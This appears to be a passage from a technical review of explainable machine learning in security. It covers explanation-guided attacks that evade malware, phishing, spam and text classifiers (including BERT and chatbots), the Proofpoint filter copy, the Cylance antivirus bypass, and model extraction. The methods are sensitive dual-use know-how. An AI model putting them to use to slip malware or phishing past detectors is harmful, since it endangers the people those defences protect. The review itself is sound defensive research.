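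Guo and colleagues make copies of a misclassified example, replace the misleading bytes with random values, and keep the correct label. They add these copies to the training data and retrain the network for 40 epochs (passes through the data). Because the misleading bytes now vary while the label stays the same, the network should learn to rely on the other bytes. In the full experiment, they replaced the top five misleading features in every misclassified example and made 2 to 15 copies of each example.

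| Classifier | False negatives before | False negatives after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binaries, O0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Binaries, O1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Binaries, O2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| Binaries, O3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |
| PDF malware | 28 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

Every count fell, though the false positives at O1 and O3 fell only slightly. The PDF classifier's errors dropped from 41 to 15 out of 3,000 files (from about 1.4% to 0.5%).

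New files probably wouldn't show the same improvement. The 41 errors match the classifier's accuracy on its test set, and the paper doesn't mention a separate set of files for checking the repair, so the copies may come from the same errors that the table counts. If so, the network was retrained on correctly labeled near-duplicates of the files it was then tested on. Some may have been exact duplicates. If each of the five replaced PDF features is equally likely to become 0 or 1, each copy has a 1 in 32 chance of being identical to the original, and the chance of at least one identical copy among the 15 made from a false positive is about 38%.

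It is also unclear how much the explanation helped. Guo and colleagues do not report the same retraining with unaltered copies of the errors, or with five randomly chosen features replaced. If either worked as well, a developer could skip LEMNA and just add the errors to the training data. When the researchers varied the number of copies used to retrain the O2 network, more copies of the false positives reduced false positives but could increase false negatives, while more copies of the false negatives reduced false negatives but could increase false positives. Part of the effect may therefore come from making the network more or less likely to report a function start.

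Even a repair that holds up on new files would not make a classifier robust in general, because it corrects errors already found in existing files and an attacker can look for new ones. Nguyen and colleagues had seen this with digit networks. After they retrained the networks on nonsense images, their search could still find others that fooled them. Guo and colleagues think blind retraining may introduce new vulnerabilities, but they don't attack their repaired classifiers to see whether their own repair avoids this. A good test would be to explain the retrained PDF classifier and check whether it still depends as heavily on JavaScript.

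### The worry about misuse

An attacker could also use LEMNA to look for weaknesses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the method with fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of odd inputs to find bugs. Criminals can use fuzzers, but the software industry has benefited greatly from them because developers use them to find and fix bugs before release.

The comparison is reasonable for finding faults, since LEMNA requires only queries and the developer can make as many as they like. It is weaker for repair. A programmer can usually correct the line that causes a crash and confirm that the crash is gone, but a developer whose classifier relies on JavaScript can't just remove that feature, because it identifies most of the malicious files. Retraining also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch the next evasive file.

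### How LEMNA compares with other methods

Warnecke and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four security systems: the PDF classifier, two detectors of Android malware and a network that detects vulnerabilities in source code. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only the classifier's outputs, while the other three methods use the network's weights. Plain gradients measure how the score responds to each feature. Integrated gradients add up these responses along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the features.

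They removed the top features one after another and tracked how fast the classifier's score for the original class fell. A smaller area under this curve means a better explanation. They also ran each method several times on the same input and measured how much of the top-ten list stayed the same. These are the results for the PDF classifier:

| Method | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Overlap between runs |
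|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.446 |
| LEMNA | 0.405 | 0.304 |
| SHAP | 0.565 | 0.411 |
| Gradients | 0.213 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.206 | 1.000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.213 | 1.000 |

LIME beat LEMNA on all four systems by the first measure, which contradicts the finding that LIME was no better than random on PDFs. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA, with three regressions instead of six, which may explain some of the disagreement. They recommend integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation to anyone who has the model's weights, and LIME to most people who don't.

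The low overlap is a problem for the repair procedure. If only about three of the top ten features reappear in a second run, the five features that a developer randomises depend partly on chance.

LEMNA and LIME also share a problem with benign files, whose variants seldom change class. Removing features from a malicious Android app often makes it look benign, but removing them from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. In one of the Android data sets, only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their variants change class. For the rest, the explanation can be empty.

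In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) used LEMNA's published code and versions of its three tests. On the PDF data, LEMNA's top-ten lists overlapped by 0.381 between two runs, so it was still unstable, but LIME did far worse at 0.116. Warnecke and colleagues found the opposite order, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend a good deal on the implementation. LEMNA was also the slowest method on the PDFs, taking 2,297 seconds for the test set compared with 194 for LIME.

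Shreekumar and colleagues propose a classifier, XSEC, which learns ten short lists of features for each class and bases its predictions on them. LEMNA's explanations named fewer features than XSEC's but generally had lower fidelity. The comparison isn't quite even, because XSEC explains its own predictions while LEMNA explains another network's. XSEC uses the same lists for every file, so they amount to a global explanation, but this design made it slightly less accurate on PDFs (98.95%, compared with 99.85% for an ordinary network). A developer also has to build the classifier this way from the start, so XSEC can't help someone examine an existing product.

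*Extending XReason* (2025) compared LIME and SHAP with a method that proves which features are enough to guarantee a prediction. On network-intrusion data, the average rank correlation with the proved explanations was only 0.18 for LIME and 0.14 for SHAP. The proved explanations sort features into just two ranks, which limits how high the correlation can be, but both figures are low even given that limit.

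Someone without the classifier's weights can also train a substitute network on its predictions and explain the substitute instead. Warnecke and colleagues tried this, using layer-wise relevance propagation for the explanations. For the PDF classifier, between five and six of the top ten features matched those from the original network, and for one of the Android classifiers about seven did.

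## Using one model's feature ranking to fool another

Warnecke and colleagues found overlap between a substitute model's top features and the original's, which could also help an attacker. The attacker could rank features on their own model, change the top ones in a malicious file, and hope that the hidden target depends on them too. Only the ranking has to carry over to the target, whereas an ordinary transfer attack needs the finished input to carry over. The attacker can also decide separately how to change each feature, which is useful when some are much harder to change than others.

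### Averaging local explanations

One way to get a global ranking is to explain a classifier's decisions on many files and average the results. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) did this for a linear support vector machine, a nonlinear one and a random forest. The data covered 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. Each feature is 1 if the app contains a given string, such as the name of a permission, and 0 if it doesn't.

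For each app $x$, they compute the relevance of feature $i$ from the derivative of the classifier's score $f$:

$$r_i = \frac{x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i}{\sum_l |x_l\,\partial f/\partial x_l|}$$

A feature that an app lacks gets a relevance of zero, and the absolute values of the app's relevances add up to 1. A feature with positive relevance pushes the prediction towards "malware". The features are then ranked by the absolute value of their average relevance over all the apps in a class.

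The order of these two operations matters. Suppose that a detector's explanations for three malicious apps look like this:

| | Sends texts | Uses encryption | Opens at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| App B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| App C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average ignoring signs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Encryption is the strongest feature in apps A and B, but its effects have opposite signs in the two apps, so an ordinary average ranks it last. Ignoring the signs ranks it first, but then an attacker can't tell whether adding or removing encryption would help fool the classifier.

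Papers use both kinds of summary. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value over 200 samples. *eDySec* (2026), which presents a detector of malicious Python packages, plots the distribution of SHAP values for each feature, which also shows the direction of the feature's effect. It notes that such a plot doesn't show how features combine in a single prediction.

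Cancellation can happen in the two nonlinear detectors that Melis and colleagues studied, but not in the linear one, where each feature has one fixed weight and is either present or absent.

Averaging can also hide a feature that matters a great deal to a few files. In one malicious app that spies on text messages, a component's name accounted for 9.72% of the linear detector's relevance, but only 0.04% of malicious apps contain that name. Even if the name matters as much in every app that contains it, its average relevance over all malware is only about 0.004%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also averaged within each of the 15 largest malware families, which helps with common families but not with one this rare.

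The three detectors had similar feature rankings, and Melis and colleagues conclude that similar changes would fool all of them, but they didn't test this. They couldn't compute derivatives for the random forest, so they fitted a nonlinear support vector machine to its predictions and explained this surrogate instead. This may have made the forest look more like the nonlinear detector than it is. The surrogate agreed with the forest on more than 99% of test apps, but about 96% of the apps are benign, so a surrogate that always predicted "benign" would have agreed almost as often.

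### Do explanations transfer?

In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) tested the attack on a detector of malicious Windows programs. The detector was a set of 100 decision trees trained on EMBER, a public collection of data on about a million programs, each described by 2,381 features. The substitute model was a small neural network.

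For each malicious program, the researchers explained the substitute model's verdict and picked out the influential features that were easy to change. They changed these one by one, trying a preset list of values for each, until the target classified the program as benign. Because each program has its own explanation, the feature ranking is local. The attacker doesn't know the target's design or training data but does have to query it repeatedly.

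The attack assumes that explanations transfer, meaning that two models trained on similar data with similar features will rank those features similarly. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the similarity between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of features in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The four explanation methods they used gave similar results.

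| Shared by substitute and target | Kendall's tau | Success using explanations | Success using a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and all features | 0.99 | 37.7% | 36.36% |
| All features | 0.80–0.89 | 34.4–35.1% | 11.54% |
| About a third of the features | 0.64–0.68 | 34.0–34.4% | 0.11% |

The success rates are shares of the malicious programs that the target originally detected. Successful attacks guided by explanations changed fewer than four features on average. An earlier attack that learned by trial and error which changes to make succeeded against the same detector less than 25% of the time.

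The attack works on about a third of the programs, but it's less clear how much the explanations contribute. In the top row, a random ranking did almost as well and needed only slightly more changes (4.10 features instead of about 3.46). The explanations seem far more valuable in the other rows, but only because the random ranking did so much worse there. Its drop is strange because a random ranking doesn't depend on the substitute. Rosenberg and colleagues did retrain the target on half the data between the first two rows, but its accuracy barely fell and the attack using explanations lost only about 3 points. They don't report how many random rankings they tried. If they used one per row, the random ranking's results may depend heavily on whether a few effective features happened to come near the top.

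The correlations are also hard to interpret. Three of the four explanation methods need a neural network's derivatives or layers, but the target consists of decision trees, which have neither. Rosenberg and colleagues don't explain how they applied these methods to the trees. The fourth method, SHAP, works on any model, so its figures are easier to accept as a measure of agreement.

Two models' feature rankings can agree and still be misleading. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that one version of SHAP, which accounts for how features occur together in the data, can credit features that the model never uses. This version can also split a feature's credit among redundant features. If a model uses one feature and three others always match it, the used feature gets only a quarter of the credit. An attacker who followed such a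 ranking might waste changes on features that have no effect.

### Ranking features without a model

An attacker may not need to explain a model. In *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) try to fool detectors of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords or card numbers. They rank features by how well they separate phishing pages from legitimate ones in labelled data. Because the ranking describes the data rather than a particular detector, the attack works only if detectors trained on that data rely on the features that separate the classes best.

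The attack scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, then moves the top $n$ features of a phishing page towards the average legitimate page:

$$x_i' = x_i + d_i\,\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_l x_l$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if legitimate pages have a higher average value for feature $i$ and −1 if they have a lower one, and $\varepsilon$ is the total change as a fraction of the sum of the page's feature values. No feature may drop below zero. For example, if a page's values add up to 10, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $n = 8$, the total change is 0.5, so each of the eight features moves by 0.0625, or about 6% of its range.

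In the first version of the work, Gressel and colleagues collected about 400,000 web pages and extracted 52 features from each page's address and code. They attacked eight detectors using the settings in this example. The detectors caught an average of 93% of the phishing pages before the attack and 35% after it. A deep network's detection rate fell from 95% to 6%, while a single decision tree's fell only from 97% to 60%.

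A later version covered five data sets and six types of model and searched for the settings that worked best against each model. The average success rate was 94%, but some of the changes were very large. On one phishing data set, the best attack on a random forest changed 32 features, and the total change was 3.7 times the sum of the page's original values.

Gressel and colleagues found that the choice of ranking method mattered far less than the number of features changed and the size of the change. This weakens the case for explaining the target carefully before attacking it, at least for this kind of data. They discuss gradient-based attacks but don't run one for comparison. They compare their attack with an earlier one that copies values from legitimate pages. On the earlier researchers' data, copying lowered the area under a detector's precision-recall curve from 99.1 to 69.4, while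 Gressel and colleagues' attack lowered it from 96.1 to 39.3.

Retraining the detectors on correctly labelled altered pages helped them recognise pages altered with the same settings, but the attack could still evade them with different settings.

### From a list of numbers to a working file

All these phishing results come from changing lists of feature values, not the websites themselves. This distinction rarely matters for image classifiers, because their features are the pixels, and any set of pixel values within the allowed range is an image. For other classifiers, a program first converts the object $z$ into features, $x = \phi(z)$. An attacker who has found a promising list $x'$ still needs an object $z'$ for which $\phi(z')$ is close to $x'$, and such an object may not exist. If $z'$ is malware, it also has to run and do the same damage as before.

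When Gressel and colleagues built real web pages, their average success rate fell from 94% to 13.05%. Rates ranged from 1.36% for a logistic regression to 24% for a decision tree. To avoid breaking the pages, they only added elements, which left them eight of the 52 features to work with. They had to extract all the features again because one addition can affect several of them. For example, adding images also increases the amount of text in the page's code.

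A small percentage change could be absurdly large in practice. In the first version, a 5% change in one feature meant adding an average of about 383,000 words to each page. The later version left that feature out because the pages grew to gigabytes. Gressel and colleagues opened 100 of the altered pages, which loaded properly and looked the same as the originals. They argue that even a 13% success rate would attract criminals who produce phishing sites in bulk.

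A further difficulty with malware is that it may need the top-ranked features to work. In the Android data, 53.89% of malicious apps request permission to send text messages, compared with 3.19% of benign ones. A detector that relies on this permission may be hard to evade even though it is easy to explain, because an app that makes money by sending texts needs the permission.

Rosenberg and colleagues skipped such features and chose properties that they judged would not affect how the program runs. They say their success rates are lower than those of attacks on images because real programs are difficult to change. But they don't report running the altered programs to check that they still worked.

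Explanations can have the same problem. Another version of SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by combining values from different files. According to *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, this method queries the detector on combinations that no real program would have. The resulting ranking may partly describe how the detector treats impossible programs.

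### One ranking for all texts

A text classifier's features are words, so an attacker can change them directly, but the result still has to be a readable sentence with the same meaning. In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) used a global ranking to choose which words to change in new texts. They built the ranking by computing SHAP values on a small separate set of texts (100 English news items or 40 Polish Wikipedia articles) and averaging them for each word. One version of the attack replaced words with synonyms, and the other deleted letters. They discarded any altered text whose similarity score to the original was below 95%.

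The attack targeted a BERT language model trained for the task and two chatbots given only a description of the categories. Both chatbots are much weaker than current ones. The table shows how often the attack changed a correct answer on new texts.

| Target | News, synonyms | News, deleted letters | Wikipedia, synonyms | Wikipedia, deleted letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.27% | 2.99% | 1.68% | 10.89% |
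| OpenChat | 7.44% | 7.85% | 0% | 0.28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.65% | 7.69% | 0.28% | 0.84% |

These rates are low, and some of the successful attacks may not have caused errors. In the printed example, a news item reports that New York should pay $14 billion more for city schools. Replacing "state" with "commonwealth" made GPT-4o-mini change its label from world news to business. But a story about school funding in New York isn't obviously world news, and a person might have chosen business. The chatbots were only 85% accurate on the news items before any attack, so there may be many such borderline cases.

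To push a text from one class to another, Gniewkowski and colleagues subtracted each word's importance for the desired class from its importance for the current one, then changed the words with the largest differences. When the replacements were synonyms, this raised BERT's average rate of switching to the desired class on the news items from 0.74% to 2.34%. The chatbots' rates changed little, from 2.65% to 2.61% for OpenChat and from 2.52% to 3.04% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers didn't test changing randomly chosen words, so it's hard to tell how much the ranking helped overall.

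They also tried to fix this by retraining BERT on altered Wikipedia articles. The success rate fell from 1.68% to 0.28% for synonyms, but only from 10.89% to 7.54% for deleted letters. They think this is because BERT splits misspelled words into unfamiliar pieces, which may differ from the pieces it saw in training.

### A new explanation after every change

A fixed ranking can become inaccurate as the attacker alters the input. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models*, avoid this by computing a new local explanation in every round. The models they attack compare compiled functions, for example to find known vulnerabilities in other programs. The attack tries to make one function look similar to an unrelated one through edits that don't change what the edited function does. Each explanation identifies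 the instructions that most affect the similarity score, and the attack tries edits there.

Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it got at least one of four compiled versions of the unrelated function into the target's five closest matches, out of a pool of 128.

| Target | Before any edits | Earlier attack | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| jTrans | 49% | 82% | 91% |
| SAFE | 41% | 78% | 81% |
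| Gemini | 53% | 63% | 67% |
| GMN | 65% | 70% | 79% |

About half of these attacks would have counted as successes without any edits. The gains over the earlier attack are also small for a test of only 100 samples (25 functions compiled in four ways). For SAFE, the difference is three samples.

The earlier attack removes each instruction in turn and measures how much the similarity score changes. This is a simple local explanation, so the comparison is between two ways of explaining the same model. The newer way chooses instructions faster. For Gemini (an academic model unrelated to Google's chatbot), this step took 33 seconds instead of 451, although the whole attack took about an hour with either method.

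Chen and colleagues also tested whether functions edited to fool one model would fool the others. Functions edited using explanations did better than those from the earlier attack in 8 of 12 pairings, by at most 3 points, and worse in the other 4, by up to 5 points. A more precise explanation of one model therefore doesn't reliably produce inputs that transfer better.

### Do successful attacks change the important features?

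Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, explain a classifier's predictions on inputs that have already been altered. For each input, they check whether each changed feature pushes the prediction towards the wrong class or still supports the right one. They use LIME for the malware detectors and SHAP for a digit classifier.

| Data | Models | Inputs where most changes helped | Changes that supported the right class |
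|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of Windows programs | 5 | 33–67% | 33–61% |
| EMBER | 2 | 95–97% | 5–7% |
| MNIST digits | 1 | 44% | 49% |

Averaged over the eight models, most of the changes helped the attack in only 55% of the fooling inputs, and 36% of all changes supported the right class. This is partly because the attacks were crude. For the digits, for example, Amich and Eshete just added random noise to the background.

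These figures don't directly show how important the changed features are, because the measure uses only the sign of each feature's weight. A changed feature with a tiny weight of the right sign counts as much as the most influential feature in the input. It is therefore still unknown how often successful attacks change the top-ranked features.

In a second experiment, Amich and Eshete explained each input before the attack and changed only features that supported the right class. The classifiers' average accuracy under attack fell from 21.5% to 8.1%, so the explanations seem to have helped. But they don't report whether the guided attack changed more features than the original one, which could account for some of the difference. They also changed only lists of features and didn't build working programs.

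The random forest result is puzzling because the guided attack reduced the model's accuracy to zero, yet according to LIME, 51% of the changes still supported the right class afterwards. Amich and Eshete note that LIME's linear approximation may be inaccurate for complex models such as forests, and that its results vary between runs. If either problem affected this result, an explanation can be good enough to guide an attack and still be wrong about many individual features.

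## A copied email filter and a reverse-engineered antivirus product

The phishing and malware detectors in the last section were built for research. In 2019, security researchers fooled parts of two commercial products, an email filter from Proofpoint and an antivirus program from Cylance. Both attacks use an idea that Lowd and Meek studied in spam filters in 2005.

### Good words

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and blocks the email if the total is too high. A spammer could delete the words with the highest weights, but those may be the ones that sell the product. In a "good word" attack, the spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds words that are common in legitimate email.

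If the email's total is $s$ above the limit and each added word lowers it by $g$ on average, the spammer needs more than $s/g$ words. With $s = 6$ and $g = 0.5$, 13 words are enough. The attack works because good words can cancel any amount of evidence in a sum. A person would still recognise an advert for fake watches as spam if a paragraph about quarterly accounts followed it, so the altered email is an adversarial input.

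The spammer still has to find out which words help an email get past the filter. If the filter reveals only whether it blocked an email, the spammer can see a word's effect only when it changes the verdict. A score shows the effect of every word. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a whole number from 1 to 999 can carry almost ten.

### Copying the Proofpoint filter

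Proofpoint's filter wrote scores of this kind into the headers of the emails it processed. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, of the consultancy Silent Break Security, used these scores to build a copy of the filter. Their talk at the DerbyCon hacker conference, *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), discussed how people who test an organisation's security by attacking it could use machine learning. They released the code as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) and described its purpose as "creating a copy-cat model for abuse".

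MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives a more detailed account. The headers contained several scores, and the researchers used correlations to choose the one that best reflected an email's general safety. This score was usually between 1 and 999, and safer emails scored higher. The researchers sent many emails through the filter, recorded this score for each, and trained a neural network to predict it from a bag of words.

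The copy is a global surrogate whose features are understandable words, but their influence can't be read directly from the model because a neural network has no single weight for each word. The researchers therefore searched the copy for inputs that showed which words had the most influence. According to MITRE, "asset" and "tyson" were among the words with good scores, and "software" and "unsub" were among those with bad ones.

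"Unsub" makes sense, since bulk mail usually has an unsubscribe link. "Tyson" is harder to explain. It may be a name that often appears in legitimate mail, or it may be a quirk of the emails the researchers sent, in which case it might influence only the copy.

The researchers tested their crafted malicious emails on the real filter, which gave them favourable scores. But MITRE doesn't report how many emails they tried, how far the scores moved or how closely the copy matched the filter. MITRE also reports no comparison with words picked from ordinary business mail, which a spammer could collect without a copy of the filter. The case shows that the approach can work on a deployed filter, but not how much better it works than guessing.

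### Proofpoint's reply

The flaw received a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities in March 2020, about six months after the talk. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), describes a way to craft emails that get better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", but doesn't report that anyone delivered one.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that a good score wouldn't get an attacker very far:

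- The copied score is an interim result that the product doesn't use directly to block spam.
- The engine that produces it handles only spam, while other parts of the product look for viruses and malware.
- Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes.
- The vast majority of customers also use a second spam engine, which updates in real time and separately for each recipient.

The last point is probably the strongest. If the second engine treats each recipient's mail differently, words that worked for one may fail for another.

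The other points are more doubtful. An interim score that doesn't block emails directly may still contribute to the final decision, and MITRE describes the crafted emails as bypassing the system. Proofpoint knows its own product better but has a reason to play down the problem, and neither says how many emails were delivered. The five-minute updates would make the copy inaccurate only if they changed how the filter weighs words. New rules could target the latest spam campaigns and leave the effect of "asset" unchanged for months. Scoring the same emails again a week later would have shown whether the copy was still accurate.

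Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same rating, along with a "medium" 4.3 under an older version of the scale. Proofpoint's rating is based on a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leak of the scores but not any spam that might get through as a result.

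Outsiders could see the scores because some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the headers still attached. Proofpoint recommended a setting that stops emails to invalid addresses before they reach those servers, and said customers could also remove the score header without making the filter less effective. These changes make the filter harder to copy but don't make it less sensitive to good words. Proofpoint later looked at that problem through a student project in 2022–23. Harvey Mudd College's *Developing Tools for Testing Adversarial Attacks Against Natural Language Classifiers* (2023) describes how the students improved tools for testing whether malicious text can evade Proofpoint's models and still be readable.

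### Inside the Cylance model

Cylance's antivirus program ran its classifier on the customer's own computer, so the Australian firm Skylight Cyber could take it apart instead of fitting a surrogate. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the program turns each file into a list $x$ of about 7,000 features and passes it through three matrices:

$$s = h_3\big(C\,h_2(B\,h_1(Ax))\big)$$

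$A$ reduces the 7,000 features to 256 numbers, $B$ turns these into another 256, and $C$ combines them into one score. The functions $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ squash the results into a limited range. The final score runs from −1 for the most malicious files to 1 for the safest, and the program's log shows it multiplied by 1,000. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers works in exactly this way, although Skylight thought the matrices were an approximation of one.

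The matrices contain about 1.86 million weights. Skylight had all of them and could have computed a gradient, but the gradient would only have shown how to change the list of features. The researchers would still have needed a working program with those features, and the code that converts a program into features is thousands of lines long.

The researchers instead looked for features that were easy to change, and found that many depended on the text inside a file. Programs contain a lot of text, such as menu labels and error messages, and adding more needn't affect how they run. But the model stored its list of known text in scrambled form, so the researchers couldn't just read the list to find text that would help a file pass as safe.

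A second component compares each file with a few dozen known families of programs and can override the main model, much like a list of exceptions. One of the families was an online game. This led Skylight to guess that the game had once caused false alarms and that Cylance had later retrained the main model to accept it, which might have left the model biased towards the game's text.

The researchers tested this on a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The model scored it −852 before they added text from the game and 999 afterward. They also ran altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them.

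As with the off-centre digits, the attack's success doesn't confirm Skylight's explanation for the bias, which may still be wrong. In September 2019, Skylight added that many other games worked just as well. If they did, the model may have learned to trust text that is typical of games, or of commercial software in general, and the researchers may have found a good candidate through the list of exceptions for the wrong reason. Testing text from an office program would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

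MITRE instead attributes the bypass to the second component overriding the main model. Skylight had considered making malware resemble one of the exempted programs, but gave up because it would have meant matching thousands of features. The scores also fit Skylight's account better, since some altered files were still detected but with much better scores than before. Added text that shifts the main model's score would have this effect, while an override would more likely work completely or not at all.

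### How often did the Cylance attack work?

Sources give four different success rates. Two come from SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* and *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-reporting centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The notice also gives Cylance's own figure.

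| Source | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | 88.54% ("close to 90%") | 384 malicious files |
| SecurityWeek | Over 83% | Skylight's claim for 384 files |
| CERT Coordination Center | About 85% | Reported rate, number of files not given |
| Cylance | 50% | Internal testing |

The first three figures probably describe the same experiment. The 88.54% (340 of the 384 files) comes from a stronger version of the attack, so the 83% may come from the original version.

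Chance can't explain the gap between Cylance's 50% and the result on 384 files if both sides tested similar malware, because the margin of error with 384 files is only about 3 percentage points. Cylance may have used different files, or counted a file as caught when another part of the product stopped it. The notice gives no details of the test.

The CERT Coordination Center concludes that finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate. This seems right, because an attacker needs only one program to get through. If five malicious programs each had an independent 50% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 97%.

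Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, also disagreed with Skylight about whether the bypass was "universal". SecurityWeek reported that Cylance called it a way to bypass one component "in certain circumstances". Skylight's method failed on more than a tenth of the files, so it wasn't strictly universal, but the "universal" perturbations for image networks didn't work on every image either.

### The repair

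Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without giving Cylance time to prepare a fix. Cylance released a fix three days later. It added checks for signs that someone has manipulated a file's features, made the model detect when some features have a disproportionate influence on the score, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Removing features can make a detector miss ordinary malware that it used to catch, as removing the JavaScript features would for the PDF classifier. Cylance's description of the fix includes no figure for this effect.

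The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text and make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on the model's similarity to neural networks that researchers had fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder.

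That gap matters because a program has to keep working after an attacker alters it. Gressel and colleagues' phishing attack became much less effective when they had to build real pages, but Rosenberg and colleagues' results on Windows malware suggest that attackers have some freedom to alter files without breaking them.

Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the flaw. But seven weeks after the original publication, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition. Skylight Cyber could not test the fix on the business edition because it had no access to it. Neither Cylance nor Skylight Cyber published the attack's success rate against the repaired model.

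Both recommend using machine learning alongside older methods such as signatures, which identify known malware by exact patterns. Adding the text to a file would not remove such a pattern. Proofpoint relied on the same principle when it cited its second spam engine in its reply.

### What the copy and the code contributed

The main advantage of copying the Proofpoint filter, rather than testing words on it one at a time, was that Pearce and Landers could get evidence about many words from each email. For example, testing each word in a 10,000-word vocabulary separately takes 10,000 emails. If an attacker instead sends 5,000 varied emails with 100 different words in each, every word appears in 50 emails on average, and a model can estimate all the words' effects together. These estimates are rougher, because the effects of words that tend to occur together are hard to separate. But the attacker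 can then test any number of emails on the copy without contacting the filter.

The exposed score contributed at least as much as the copy. With no score to learn from, the researchers would have had only verdicts.

Direct access showed Skylight how the program turns files into features, which a surrogate fitted to scores would have been unlikely to reveal. Skylight learned from this that text mattered and was easy to add, and the list of exceptions then suggested which text to try. Someone fitting a surrogate would have had to think of including text among the features, and the training files would have had to contain the right kind of text.

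Skylight's researchers used their access to find one promising group of features, then made a guess and tested it. They didn't work out which features matter most across all files, as a global explanation would. The scoring function ran on their own computer, so they could test as often as they liked, which was probably as useful as seeing the weights.

A third case in the MITRE catalogue lies between these two. Kaspersky's antivirus product computes a file's features on the user's computer and sends them to a classifier in the cloud. Without access to the classifier's weights, the company's own researchers took apart the local program to learn the features, then trained a substitute model on the product's verdicts. They used the substitute's gradients to alter malware, and most of the altered files evaded the real classifier.

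### Do explanations make a model easier to copy?

Building a copy that agrees with a hidden model is called model extraction. The people who copied Proofpoint's filter could see its scores but got no explanations. Some services now return an explanation with each prediction, which might make them easier to copy.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction. They argue that the right test compares the same attacker with and without the explanation:

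$$\Delta = M(\text{predictions and explanations}) - M(\text{predictions only})$$

$M$ is a measure of success, such as the copy's fidelity after a fixed number of queries. The attacker's background knowledge, number of queries and method should be the same in both terms. Many of the studies changed several of these at once, so their results don't show how much the explanation contributed.

How much an explanation reveals about a hidden model depends heavily on the type of explanation. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 + b$. Its gradient is $(3, -1, 0.5)$ everywhere, so one gradient explanation reveals all the weights, and one prediction then reveals $b$. An explanation that only ranks the features fits infinitely many models.

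Experiments with gradients show a similar advantage for more complicated models. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Milli and colleagues in which a copy of an MNIST network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. The gap may partly reflect that each gradient contains 784 numbers, while each label is one of ten digits. In another study, training copies on both explanations and predictions raised accuracy by only 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, but by 9.25 points on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

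*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested feature rankings, which are closer to what someone gets from reading a surrogate. It analyzed Autolycus, an earlier extraction attack by Oksuz and colleagues. Autolycus starts with a few inputs, requests a LIME or SHAP explanation of each from the service, changes the highest-ranked features, and submits the changed inputs. It then trains a copy of the model on all the answers.

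Magara and colleagues ran the attack on 30 combinations of six data sets and five types of model. On average, the copies were just as good when features were chosen at random instead of by ranking. Compared with random choice, SHAP's ranking changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to 1.35) and LIME's by −0.64 points. Rankings helped with some models and hurt with others, by as much as 15 points.

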